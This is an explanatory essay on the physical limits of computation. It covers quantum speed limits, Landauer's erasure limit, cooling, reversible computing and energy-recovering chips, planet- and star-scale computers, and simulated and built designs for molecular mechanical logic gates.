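Jordan still considers unlimited speed unlikely, because bits take up space and signals cannot travel faster than light, which sets a separate limit. In diamond, with one bit per atom, light takes about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between neighbouring atoms. If each operation involves two neighbouring atoms, the limit is around 10¹⁸ operations per atom per second, or 10⁴⁴ for the kilogram. The 5 × 10⁴⁰ limit therefore applies to machines in which every operation produces a distinct state, as in conventional computers. Jordan's machine could in principle exceed it, but he does not know whether such a machine could be made to tolerate noise.

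A single quantum bit can solve one particular problem faster than the limit for classical hardware allows, because it uses states that are not perfectly distinguishable (Sinitsyn, 2017, *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*).

Relativity offers another possible loophole. Time passes more slowly near a black hole, so someone could leave a computer running far away, wait near the hole, and return to an answer that took the computer much longer to find. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that energy limits this speed-up too. If the observer and computer can withstand energies up to E, the speed-up can grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) no more than about E/ħ times a second. They treat the Bekenstein bound as the equivalent limit for memory, with length in place of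 time. Their limit is extremely loose for practical purposes, but it rules out the infinite speed-ups needed to solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve in any amount of time.

### Chips and brains beside the ceiling

Nvidia advertises about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ four-bit operations a second for its 2026 Vera Rubin rack, which contains 72 AI processors. If the rack weighs about two tonnes, that is roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilogram. Each four-bit multiplication or addition takes perhaps a hundred elementary logic operations, so it is fairer to compare the ceiling with about 2 × 10¹⁷ elementary operations a second per kilogram. Most of the rack is metal, and counting only the few grams of silicon in each processor would raise this figure about ten-thousand-fold. It would still be some 10¹⁹ times below the ceiling for a solid.

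One reason for the gap, according to Lloyd, is that a conventional computer uses a huge number of electrons to register a single bit. He notes that this redundancy makes computers reliable and possible to manufacture.

Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates for the human brain imply 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilogram, assuming a 1.4-kilogram brain. The rack falls within that range. These figures depend heavily on what counts as an operation. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) counts the information processing involved in metabolism and reproduction, and by that measure living things process vastly more information than computers do. Even so, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) puts biological information processing far below the quantum limit.

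| One kilogram of… | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The ultimate laptop | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | All rest energy used |
| Solid carbon | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | One electronvolt per atom |
| Ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | Lloyd's estimate |
| Nanotube circuitry | 3 × 10²⁵ | Kurzweil's forecast, assuming twice the density of water |
| AI rack, 2026 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | Advertised four-bit arithmetic |
| Human brain | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁵ | Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates |

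The quantum speed limit is therefore compatible with the first premise of the intelligence-explosion argument, that matter can hold far more computation than today's chips do. Kurzweil's nanotube forecast is about 10¹⁵ times below the ceiling for a solid.

But a ceiling gives no reason to think that anyone can build a machine close to it. Likewise, by E = mc², a kilogram of sand contains the energy of a 21-megaton bomb, but nobody can run a power station on sand. Lloyd calculates that computers would reach the ultimate laptop's speed in about 250 years if their performance kept doubling every two years, though he thinks the trend is highly unlikely to last that long. At the same pace, getting from the 2026 rack's performance to the solid ceiling would take about 155 years.

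The ceiling does rule out brute force on problems that grow exponentially. In Kurzweil's proof-search example, a kilogram of solid carbon computing at its ceiling would reach 41 steps in the time the 2023 Google system takes to reach 20, and the ultimate laptop would reach 51.

The ceiling treats every atom as a logic gate working at full speed, so any practical design also falls well below it. If each logic element takes a million atoms and runs at Kurzweil's trillion cycles a second, the kilogram performs 5 × 10³¹ operations a second. The size of the elements reduces the total by a factor of a million, and their slower speed reduces it by another factor of a thousand, before any allowance for wiring, power or cooling.

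## How much of that computation could be powered and cooled?

A computer must release heat when it erases information, which keeps a solid block far below the quantum speed limit. At room temperature, a kilogram of matter supplied with one kilowatt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second, about 10¹⁷ times less than the 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second that the quantum limit allows it. A computer can get around the heat limit by erasing less, but it then needs more memory and usually has to run more slowly.

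### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that erasing one bit can release. It is

kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A single gas molecule in a box shows where the heat comes from. Suppose a partition divides the box in half, and the molecule stores a 0 when it is on the left and a 1 when it is on the right. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, whichever side it started on. A machine could do this by removing the partition and pushing a piston in from the right to the middle. The molecule keeps bouncing off the piston, so halving the volume takes at least kT ln 2 of work, and the molecule passes that energy to the walls as heat.

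The machine could avoid the work by first checking which side the molecule is on. But it would have to store the answer, so the bit would move into the machine's memory instead of disappearing. The general reason, according to Lloyd, is that the laws of physics never take two different starting states to the same end state, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it increases their entropy (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements they could be in), and the surroundings warm up.

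The limit does not apply to operations that lose no information. NOT is such an operation, because its input can be worked out from its output. AND does lose information, since an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. John von Neumann was therefore wrong when he speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of heat.

Nobody tested the limit for about fifty years, because the heat is so small. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes an experiment much like the molecule in the box. The researchers used laser light to trap a microscopic bead with two resting places, one for 0 and one for 1. They erased the bit by changing the trap so that the bead always finished in the same place. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat fell and levelled off at the Landauer limit.

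Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, extended the test to tiny magnets, which are closer to practical memory. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) reports good agreement in a small mechanical bar with two stable positions, and *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites later tests with a single atom and with superconducting circuits. The agreement across such different devices is strong evidence for the limit, but it doesn't show that a fast computer could work close to it, because quick erasure releases extra heat.

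### The power bill for a kilogram

If a kilogram of carbon performed 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second and erased one bit with each, it would release at least 1.4 × 10²⁰ watts of heat at room temperature. That is roughly a thousand times the power Earth absorbs from sunlight, and it would vaporise the carbon in less than a trillionth of a second.

A one-kilowatt power supply would allow at most 3.5 × 10²³ erasures a second, or about one per atom every 140 seconds, so nearly all the atoms would be idle at any given moment.

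More modest designs have the same problem. The kilogram of million-atom logic elements, at 5 × 10³¹ operations a second, would release about 140 gigawatts of heat if it erased a bit at every operation. A one-gigawatt power station could run seven grams of it, and all the sunlight that Earth absorbs could run about 850 tonnes. Most of a mountain made of this material would have to stay switched off, so energy and heat limit ordinary computing long before the supply of matter does.

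Cooling the computer doesn't help on Earth. The Landauer limit falls in proportion to the temperature, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. With the refrigerator's work included, the minimum energy for erasure is at least as high as it would be at room temperature.

Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and their co-authors estimated that artificial computing uses about two ten-millionths of the energy Earth receives in sunlight, according to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021). They projected that if computing kept growing exponentially, its power demand would exceed the biosphere's in roughly a century.

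### How far chips are from the limit

Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card draws up to 360 watts and has an advertised speed of 1.8 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations a second. Each operation therefore uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, including the energy for moving data and running the memory. If we assume that each four-bit operation consists of a hundred elementary logic operations, each elementary operation uses about 700,000 times the Landauer limit. The factor of a hundred is a rough guess, so the true ratio could easily be several times larger or smaller.

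Most of this energy goes to moving electric charge. A chip represents a 1 by charging a small piece of circuitry and returns it to 0 by draining the charge, which releases the stored energy as heat. That loss depends on the energy of the signal. According to *RENESIS* (2026), logically irreversible operations therefore dissipate energy on the scale of switching rather than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit.

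Chipmakers can reduce the energy of each signal, but not to the Landauer limit, because the random motion of atoms would then flip bits constantly. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, notes that if an energy barrier of height E protects a bit, the chance of noise flipping it is proportional to e^(−E/kT). A barrier of 60kT makes this factor about 10⁻²⁶. A chip that dissipated that much energy at every switch would operate at nearly ninety times the Landauer limit. On these figures, conventional chips could become about 8,000 times more efficient before noise stopped further gains.

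Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, cite a finding by Koomey and colleagues that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 18 months for more than six decades. At that rate, an 8,000-fold improvement would take about 20 years.

### Getting heat out of a solid block

Heat becomes harder to remove as a computer grows. Doubling the width of a cube gives it eight times the volume, and so eight times the heat, but only four times the surface through which the heat can leave. Flat chips avoid the problem because every transistor is close to a surface.

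For a ball that cools only by radiating from its surface, the largest possible radius is

R = 3σT⁴/P,

where P is the heat released per cubic metre, T is the highest temperature the material can stand and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. In a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg applies this to a material that releases 100 watts per cubic centimetre, and finds that the ball could be no more than 29 centimetres in radius. Even that assumes a white-hot ball at 3,600 kelvin, near the point where molecular matter melts. If the computer had to stay below 350 kelvin, already warm for electronics, the maximum radius would be about a fortieth of a millimetre.

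A pumped coolant can remove much more heat. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler estimates that fluid flowing through a finely branching network of channels could carry about 100 kilowatts out of a cubic centimetre. At the Landauer limit, that would allow 3.5 × 10²⁵ erasures a second. A kilogram with the density of diamond could therefore perform about 10²⁸ erasures a second, 1/5,000 of what the kilogram of million-atom logic elements would need. Sandberg considers a molecular computer that is much sparser, with 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, but whose bits each switch 10¹⁵ times a second. It would release 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre, 28 times what Drexler's system could remove.

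Drexler's figure is for a small block. In a larger one, coolant for the interior has to pass through the outer layers, so pipes take up a growing share of the space. In the model in Sandberg's blog post, the volume left for computing eventually grows only with the square of the radius, so doubling the width of a very large machine gives it about four times as much computing material rather than eight.

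### Computing without erasing

In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible operations, which lose no information. The Toffoli gate is one such operation. It has three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. When the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again to the outputs restores the original inputs.

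Reversible gates leave behind intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates were meant to avoid. Bennett's solution has three stages. The computer first runs the calculation forwards and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which is reversible because the memory's previous contents are known. Finally, it runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its original blank state and leaves only the input and the answer.

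This takes roughly twice as many steps as the original calculation and enough memory to hold its entire history. A computer can use less memory by repeating work. Suppose a calculation has four stages, and the machine has room for three saved results besides the input. It can clear a result only by running the stage that produced it backwards, which requires the previous result to be in memory. It computes results 1 and 2, clears 1, computes 3 and 4, clears 3, computes 1 again, and then clears 2 and 1, leaving result 4, the answer. This takes nine moves instead of four, and the machine erases nothing.

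According to Thumann and Soloveichik, room for one more saved result doubles the length of calculation the machine can finish this way, but nearly triples the number of moves. With room for eight, it can finish a calculation of 128 stages, but Bennett's procedure takes 2,187 moves to do so, about 17 per stage.

At some point, erasing a result takes less energy than removing it reversibly. Thumann and Soloveichik assign an energy to each reversible move and each erasure, and prove that the best plan for a long calculation is to repeat a reversible block of a certain length and erase one result after each block. Suppose an erasure takes as much energy as eight moves and the machine has room for four saved results. The best block is then the four-stage calculation above, which takes nine moves and one erasure, or 9 + 8 = 17 units of energy. Erasing every old result would take 36 units for the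 same four stages, so reversible computing roughly halves the energy here. If an erasure takes less energy than a move, the machine should erase every old result.

Reversible steps waste some energy because real circuits have resistance. When a chip suddenly applies its full voltage to an uncharged wire, a large current flows and wastes energy as heat. If the voltage rises gradually, which engineers call adiabatic operation, the current stays small and the circuit can later recover most of the energy. Doubling the time a step takes roughly halves the energy it wastes, so the loss approaches zero only as the computer slows to a standstill. A machine that coasted through its calculation might escape this trade-off, but it would need isolation from thermal noise.

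Slowing down also makes extra matter useful again. A reversible gate running at half speed wastes half as much energy per step and takes half as many steps per second, so it gives off a quarter of the heat. Four times as many gates at half speed therefore do twice as much computing for the same total heat. With a fixed power supply, a reversible computer needs a million times more hardware to do a thousand times more computing per second, if the program can run in parallel.

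The computer must still erase some information to correct errors. A one-kilowatt reversible computer running at 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second would exceed its power budget if it made more than one error in about 10¹⁷ operations, even if it had no other losses. High energy barriers make thermal errors rare, and a reversible machine does not have to lose the barrier energy as heat each time it switches. Sandberg also points out that a computer cannot always undo information it has taken in from an unpredictable outside world. He still expects error correction and outside contact to need relatively little energy.

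### Chips that recover energy

The London company Vaire Computing has built a test chip, Ice River, that reuses some of its energy. It combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, so that the voltage rises and falls gradually. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, says it is the first chip to have both. In a test in August 2025, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

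Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors, on a chip handling data at 500 megahertz. If the factor is the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, the adder saves 29 per cent, which agrees with the August result, and the capacitor array, which does no logic, saves 44 per cent. DevX's *Vaire unveils AI chip promising energy cuts* reported Vaire's earlier claim that the technology could halve the electricity used for many computations, but no one had independently verified it at the time.

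A 30 per cent saving is tiny beside a gap of several hundred thousand, but Vaire was not yet trying to build a competitive processor. Its chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the engineers had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*). Their second chip is meant to compete on performance, power and area. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer who does not work for Vaire, told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow. Designers can make up for this by packing the cooler chips more closely, at extra cost.

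*RENESIS* (2026) presents software that converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible adiabatic one and compares the energy recovered with the overhead of the added wiring and backward steps. This approach suits repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that the converted chip will take up more area than the original.

### Computers the size of planets and stars

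Sandberg sketches a planet-sized computer called Zeus, a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It would run at 4 kelvin, where erasing a bit takes little energy, but a surface that cold radiates very little heat. The whole planet could radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of ten large power stations, and that would limit it to 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second. Just over five kilograms of the million-atom logic elements would reach that limit if they erased a bit at every operation.

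Zeus therefore has to be almost perfectly reversible. Sandberg estimates that it could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, which leaves an average of 10⁻³⁹ joules for each. That is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times below the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin, and the circuits switch in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Since real reversible circuits waste more energy the faster they run, Zeus is better read as an upper limit than as a design. Most of its interior would be wiring, with the processors in a layer about 1,350 metres thick.

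A larger power supply requires a star. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of structures that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. Sandberg's version, Uranos, orbits at the Earth's distance from the Sun and has 3 × 10²⁵ watts for computing, enough for 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures a second. He assumes that it converts 30 per cent of sunlight into useful power, but that should give about four times as much power and four times as many erasures.

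Robert Bradbury proposed surrounding one such sphere with others, like Russian dolls, so that each shell could run on the waste heat of the shell inside it. He called this a Matrioshka brain. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) argues for this arrangement, suggesting that an inner swarm might release its heat at 300 kelvin and an outer one could use it and release it again at perhaps 100 kelvin.

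Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds little or no advantage in the extra shells. He calculates that a sphere at temperature T, around a star of power L and surface temperature T*, can perform at most

(4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

erasing operations a second. The factor of 4/3 arises because radiation carries away more entropy than the same amount of energy flowing as ordinary heat. All the entropy from the computing has to leave through the outermost shell, so the temperature of that shell sets the total. A single shell of the same size could do as much computing as the whole nest.

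Larger shells are colder and can erase more bits, but they use material inefficiently. Moving a shell from the Earth's distance to four times as far from the Sun would halve its temperature and roughly double its computing rate, but would require sixteen times the area. Wright concludes that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. Even a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would take roughly the mass of the Earth. Humanity has so far put about a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into orbit.

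| Energy budget | Watts | Temperature | Most erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kilowatt | 10³ | 300 K | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| One-gigawatt power station | 10⁹ | 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Zeus | 10¹⁰ | 4 K | 2.6 × 10³² |
| All sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 300 K | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| Uranos | 3 × 10²⁵ | 395 K | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 90 per cent of the Sun's output | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 290 K | 10⁴⁷ |

The last row comes from *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023). If every operation erases a bit, that power could run about 2,500 tonnes of carbon at its quantum speed limit, or about 2.5 trillion tonnes of the million-atom logic elements. The second amount is less than a billionth of the Earth's mass.

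## Could logic circuits be made from molecule-sized moving parts?

Nobody has built a working circuit from rigid, molecule-sized moving parts, but engineers have designed several and simulated some of their components. Charles Babbage planned a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, and Konrad Zuse completed a mechanical digital computer, the Z1, in 1938. Moving parts suit reversible computing because a mechanism can run backwards, and the designers expect molecular versions to waste far less energy than today's chips.

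### Rod logic

The best-known design is rod logic, which Drexler began in the 1980s and developed in *Nanosystems*. It uses stiff rods about a nanometre wide that slide in a solid housing and cross one another at right angles. Each rod carries knobs, and where two rods cross, how far the first has slid determines whether its knob blocks a knob on the second.

An output rod that crosses two input rods can act as an AND gate. Each input rod blocks the output rod until the input rod slides forward. A rod that has slid forward counts as a 1, so when the clock pushes the output rod, it moves only if both inputs are 1. If a moved output rod counts as 0 instead, the gate computes NAND, the reverse of AND, and any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates alone.

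*Nanomedicine, Volume I* summarises Drexler's estimates that a gate would take up about 16 cubic nanometres and a rod would switch in a tenth of a nanosecond. His benchmark computer would fit a million gates and 10,000 registers (memory cells) in a cube 400 nanometres wide. It would weigh 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, perform about a billion operations a second and use 60 nanowatts.

Each gate loses about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, less than 1/200 of the Landauer limit. A million gates running at a billion cycles a second account for only 13 of the 60 nanowatts. Memory probably accounts for most of the rest. To reset a register, a rod squeezes a loose ball into one end of its channel, much as the piston squeezes the gas molecule in the Landauer example. If all 10,000 registers erase a bit every cycle, they release at least 29 nanowatts of heat.

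A kilogram of these computers would contain 10¹⁶ machines and perform about 10³¹ gate operations a second. A kilogram of the million-atom logic elements in earlier sections would perform 5 × 10³¹. The totals are close because rod logic runs a thousand times slower but needs only about 5,000 atoms per gate. The kilogram of rod-logic computers would use 600 megawatts, about a fiftieth of what it would release if every gate operation erased a bit. That is still over 900 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, and Drexler's cooling system could remove about 100, so only about a tenth of a large block could run at full speed.

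### Links and joints

Most of the energy Drexler's design wasted was lost to friction in the sleeves around its moving parts. In *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018) design logic without sliding parts, using only stiff bars, called links, and joints that let the links pivot. In a molecular version, the links would be strongly bonded carbon structures and each joint would turn on single chemical bonds.

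These parts combine to form a mechanism called a lock. Two upright links of equal length, hinged to a base at the bottom and a crossbar at the top, form a frame that can lean to the right, like a rectangle collapsing into a parallelogram. A third upright inside the frame leans with it if its length and angle match those of the other two, but the frame jams if the angle differs.

A lock consists of two such frames joined by a shared link, and only one frame can move at a time. When both frames stand upright, the shared link is parallel to the uprights in each, so either frame can move. If the upper frame leans, it tilts the shared link out of parallel with the lower frame's uprights, which jams the lower frame. The lower frame can jam the upper one in the same way.

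The second mechanism, a balance, is a bar with joints at both ends and in the middle. Each end connects to a lock. The clock that drives the whole machine pushes the middle joint at regular intervals. If a lock holds one end still, the other end has to swing forward.

A simple gate with one balance and two locks works in three steps:

1. Everything starts at rest, with both locks free.
2. The input moves one half of one lock, which jams the half attached to the balance.
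3. The clock pushes the balance. Its jammed end stays still, so its free end carries the push to the output on that side.

Merkle and his co-authors represent each bit with a pair of links, one that moves for a 0 and one that moves for a 1. To make a NAND gate, they chain several balances and locks so that the inputs determine where the clock's push goes. The push reaches the output link for 0 if both inputs are 1, and the output link for 1 otherwise.

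NAND gates alone cannot store anything, because their outputs return to rest with their inputs. The designers make memory by adding a third lock to the simple gate. A push from the clock copies the input into this lock, which passes it to the next cell. Four cells driven by four staggered clock signals can hold one bit by passing it along before each cell resets. With NAND gates and memory, the design is computationally universal.

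The clock can also run in reverse and send the data back the way it came. For calculations that must lose no information, the team designed a Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third bit is 1 and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

### The energy estimate and what it omits

Merkle and colleagues estimate that one joint loses 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules to friction when it turns about a radian (57 degrees) at 100 million cycles a second. That is roughly a millionth of the Landauer limit. A complete lock has several joints and loses about ten times as much. Their molecular model of a lock contains 120,695 atoms and measures 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of one of Drexler's gates.

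With friction this low, a kilogram of these locks, all working at 100 megahertz, would perform about 5.6 × 10²⁸ lock operations a second and lose around 1.3 kilowatts to friction. If each operation erased a bit, the same kilogram would release at least 160 megawatts of heat.

Friction in the joints would account for only part of the energy a working computer loses. The links must start and stop on every cycle, and the drive system has to recover their kinetic energy each time. Using the deliberately pessimistic mass and speed that Merkle's team assume, I calculate that a lock's moving parts carry about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at top speed. This is more than 700,000 times the lock's estimated friction loss, so the drive would have to recover almost all of this energy for friction to be the main loss.

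Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, doubt that springs could recover energy so well. They point to the vibrating arms in atomic force microscopes, which in a very good vacuum lose between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of their energy per radian of oscillation. If the lock's drive did equally well, each cycle would lose between 1.1 × 10⁻²³ and 1.1 × 10⁻²² joules. That is hundreds to thousands of times the friction figure, though still at least 25 times below the Landauer limit. Real logic parts would probably do worse than these purpose-built arms. Losses would also rise with speed, because kinetic energy grows with the square of the clock rate. At one gigahertz, the same fractional losses would bring the lock close to the Landauer limit or above it.

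A joint's energy also varies slightly with its angle. Turning a joint past its highest-energy angle takes about 8 × 10⁻²² joules, some 350,000 times the friction loss, and the machine must recover this energy as the joint turns further. Merkle's team suggest setting the joints at the two ends of a link 60 degrees out of step, so that one releases energy as the other absorbs it.

The estimate also leaves out the clock mechanism and any erased bits. Erasing a single bit takes at least as much energy as is lost to friction in 120,000 lock operations, so even rare erasures could account for most of the total energy use. The figure also comes from a model of a flawless joint, and a misplaced atom could add friction or jam a lock.

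### How the friction was estimated

The friction figure comes from *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (Hogg, Moses and Allis, 2017), which simulated a small diamond rotor held at each end by a carbon bond inside a diamond housing, 10,345 atoms in all, at 300 kelvin. Each simulation covered only five nanoseconds, which was too short to measure friction by spinning the rotor and watching it slow down, because the rotor would take about 70 nanoseconds to lose most of its spin.

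They measured its random jitter instead. The surrounding atoms constantly jostle the rotor, and the same jostling causes friction, so the size of the random changes in spin reveals the strength of the drag. In symbols,

σ² = 2kTJγ,

where σ measures the random changes in angular momentum (the amount of spin), J is the rotor's resistance to changes in spin, and γ is the rate at which friction slows it. Multiplying J by γ gives the drag coefficient. The energy lost in turning through an angle φ in a time t is then

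E = Jγφ²/t.

The rotor's drag coefficient was 2.4 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m²/s, plus or minus about 40 per cent. For a turn of one radian in 10 nanoseconds, the second formula gives 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules.

Hogg's team first tested the method on one carbon nanotube spinning inside another. This pair has 120 times as much drag and slows quickly enough to measure directly. The jitter in the first tenth of a nanosecond gave a slowing rate of 0.45 per nanosecond. Watching the tube slow over a full nanosecond gave 0.40, a difference well within the uncertainty.

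The method therefore looks sound, but applying its result to a computer takes some extrapolation. The simulated rotor spun at 100 radians per nanosecond, about a thousand times faster than a joint in the lock would turn. It made full revolutions, which averaged out the effect of its preferred angles, whereas a logic joint would swing back and forth through part of a turn. In a lock, the rotor would also be attached to long links that could carry energy away, and Merkle's team acknowledge that these could change the drag. Since Hogg and Moses also worked on the 2018 design, an independent simulation of a complete moving lock would be valuable.

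### Does thermal noise spoil it?

Heat makes molecular parts shake, and a part that shakes too far can cause an error. A single joint in the link design is fairly stiff. From the stiffness Merkle's team calculate, I estimate that it would shake sideways by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, while the lock's movements are up to 10 nanometres. A chain of parts is less stiff than any one of them, so shaking becomes a bigger problem in a circuit.

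Seet and colleagues simulated whole gates of a different design from Merkle's, including thermal noise. The rigid parts are made of beads that represent clusters of atoms, and a rotating external force drives them. The parts are so light that even at 2.87 gigahertz they have little kinetic energy beyond that of their thermal motion. The simulation includes air drag but does not represent a specific molecule that a chemist could try to make.

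A single NAND gate worked well. When the researchers ran it forwards and then backwards, it wasted energy in proportion to its speed, as a reversible machine should. They saw no errors in 120,000 runs, even at four times room temperature in kelvin.

Two gates connected directly in a row gave the wrong answer 4.6 per cent of the time, and three did so 12.9 per cent of the time. The chain was too flexible, and the parts that strengthen each signal sometimes acted before it arrived. The researchers solved this by making each gate wait for the one before it, a scheme they call phased chaining. With this scheme and extra signal boosters, they ran a half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits, and saw no errors in 4,800 runs of each input change at twice room temperature.

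Thousands of error-free runs are too few to show that gates are reliable enough for a computer. A harder test switched a gate directly between two sets of inputs at four times room temperature, and the worst case failed five times in 10,000. If errors become exponentially rarer as the temperature falls, as a simple energy barrier would imply, the error rate at room temperature would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is a crude extrapolation, but at that rate a million gates running at 1.44 gigahertz could make around 90 errors a second. A practical machine would need stiffer gates or error correction, which itself uses energy.

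Phased chaining is also slow, because each gate must hold its result until all the later gates have finished, and hard to control, because a chain of *n* gates needs *n* + 1 separate drives. Conventional processors avoid the delay by pipelining, or starting the next calculation before the previous one has left the circuit. A three-gate circuit can then produce two answers in five units of time instead of nine.

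In *Pipelined information flow in molecular mechanical circuits leads to increased error*, Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2023) tried pipelining with similar parts. In a two-bit circuit, new data overwrote old data, so the circuit could not always retrace its steps. When it ran backwards and reached the wrong state, its parts clashed and wasted about 75kT of energy, more than a hundred times the Landauer limit. Slowing the clock 300-fold reduced the share of failed reversals only from 49 to 12.5 per cent.

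The extra loss disappeared when the researchers added a part that supplied the missing bit. In a chain of four gates, the last gate still gave wrong answers in 3.4 per cent of runs. With a new coupling that kept neighbouring gates from disturbing each other, the researchers detected no errors at up to three times room temperature, and the energy loss again fell as the gates ran more slowly.

These simulations suggest that thermal noise does not rule out very efficient mechanical logic. They also show that a low-energy computer needs more than low-friction joints. The circuit must preserve its intermediate results, as Bennett's reversible procedure does, and its gates must act in the right order.

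### What has been built

The mechanical computers and gates built so far are mostly much larger than molecules. Electronics Online's *Mechanical computer operates without electricity or chips* (2026) describes a machine from St. Olaf College and Syracuse University that performs simple computations without a battery. *Multi‐Instably Mechanical Systems for Computing‐Storing Functions* demonstrates logic gates and a half-adder made from 3D-printed beams, but the beams work by opening and closing electrical contacts.

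In *Additively manufacturable micro-mechanical logic gates* (2019), Song, Panas and colleagues from UCLA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory came closer to a microscopic version. Their gates use thin beams that buckle when squeezed from the ends. A beam stores a 1 when it bows upwards and a 0 when it bows downwards. Both positions hold the same energy, so in theory a gate could switch between them with almost no loss.

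Researchers printed complete NAND gates about 25 centimetres and 2.5 centimetres wide. At the micrometre scale, they made a single two-position element, 38 micrometres across, and flipped it with focused laser light. They estimate that the method could produce whole gates 100 micrometres wide that run at megahertz speeds. Such a gate would still be about 3,000 times as wide as Merkle's molecular lock. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Material Logic* gives more immediate reasons for the work, such as building computers that need no electrical power and can survive extreme environments.

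Merkle's team calculate that standard techniques for making microscopic machines could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors onto a chip 2.8 centimetres square. That would match Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971. Drexler estimates that a rod-logic computer of similar complexity would fit in a cube 33 nanometres wide.

Other groups compute with vibrations. Hirsch, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Nanomechanical Computing*, demonstrated a gate whose vibrating element has two stable states, small vibrations for 0 and large ones for 1. Sound waves carry its inputs and outputs, so the gates need no electrical wiring between them. *Programming nanomechanical computation with light* (2026) reports an OR gate that uses the vibrations of a nanoscale beam to respond to a continuous stream of inputs. *Thermoelastic wave-based logic for mechanically cognitive materials* (2025)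 presents designs for a full adder, which adds three bits, and for an oscillator that could serve as a clock. These devices are useful tests of mechanical logic, but none uses single-bond joints, so they don't test Merkle's friction estimate.

According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the experiments closest to molecular size date from 1996. Researchers made a reversible mechanical latch about 50 nanometres in size, operated it with an atomic force microscope, and noted that it resembled one of Drexler's gates. At IBM's Zurich laboratory, James Gimzewski and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to slide ball-shaped carbon molecules along steps in a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. In both cases a large instrument moved the parts, whereas a computer's parts would need to move one another billions of times.

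### Would electronics do better?

Electronic devices of the same size would probably be faster, because an atomic nucleus is thousands of times heavier than an electron and a push travels through a solid only at the speed of sound. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts the fastest mechanical switching at about 50 picoseconds and suggests that electronic devices could be 1,000 to 10,000 times quicker. Chips in 2026, however, run at a few gigahertz, only a few times faster than rod logic would, partly because faster switching would produce too much heat.

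Mechanical logic has a stronger case on energy. Seet and colleagues cite an estimate that a standard transistor must use at least 100kT per switch, about 140 times the Landauer limit. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) compares designs by the energy lost per operation multiplied by the time the operation takes. It finds the link design about a million times better on this measure than the last generation of conventional transistors the industry expected. That comparison uses the designers' optimistic friction figure.

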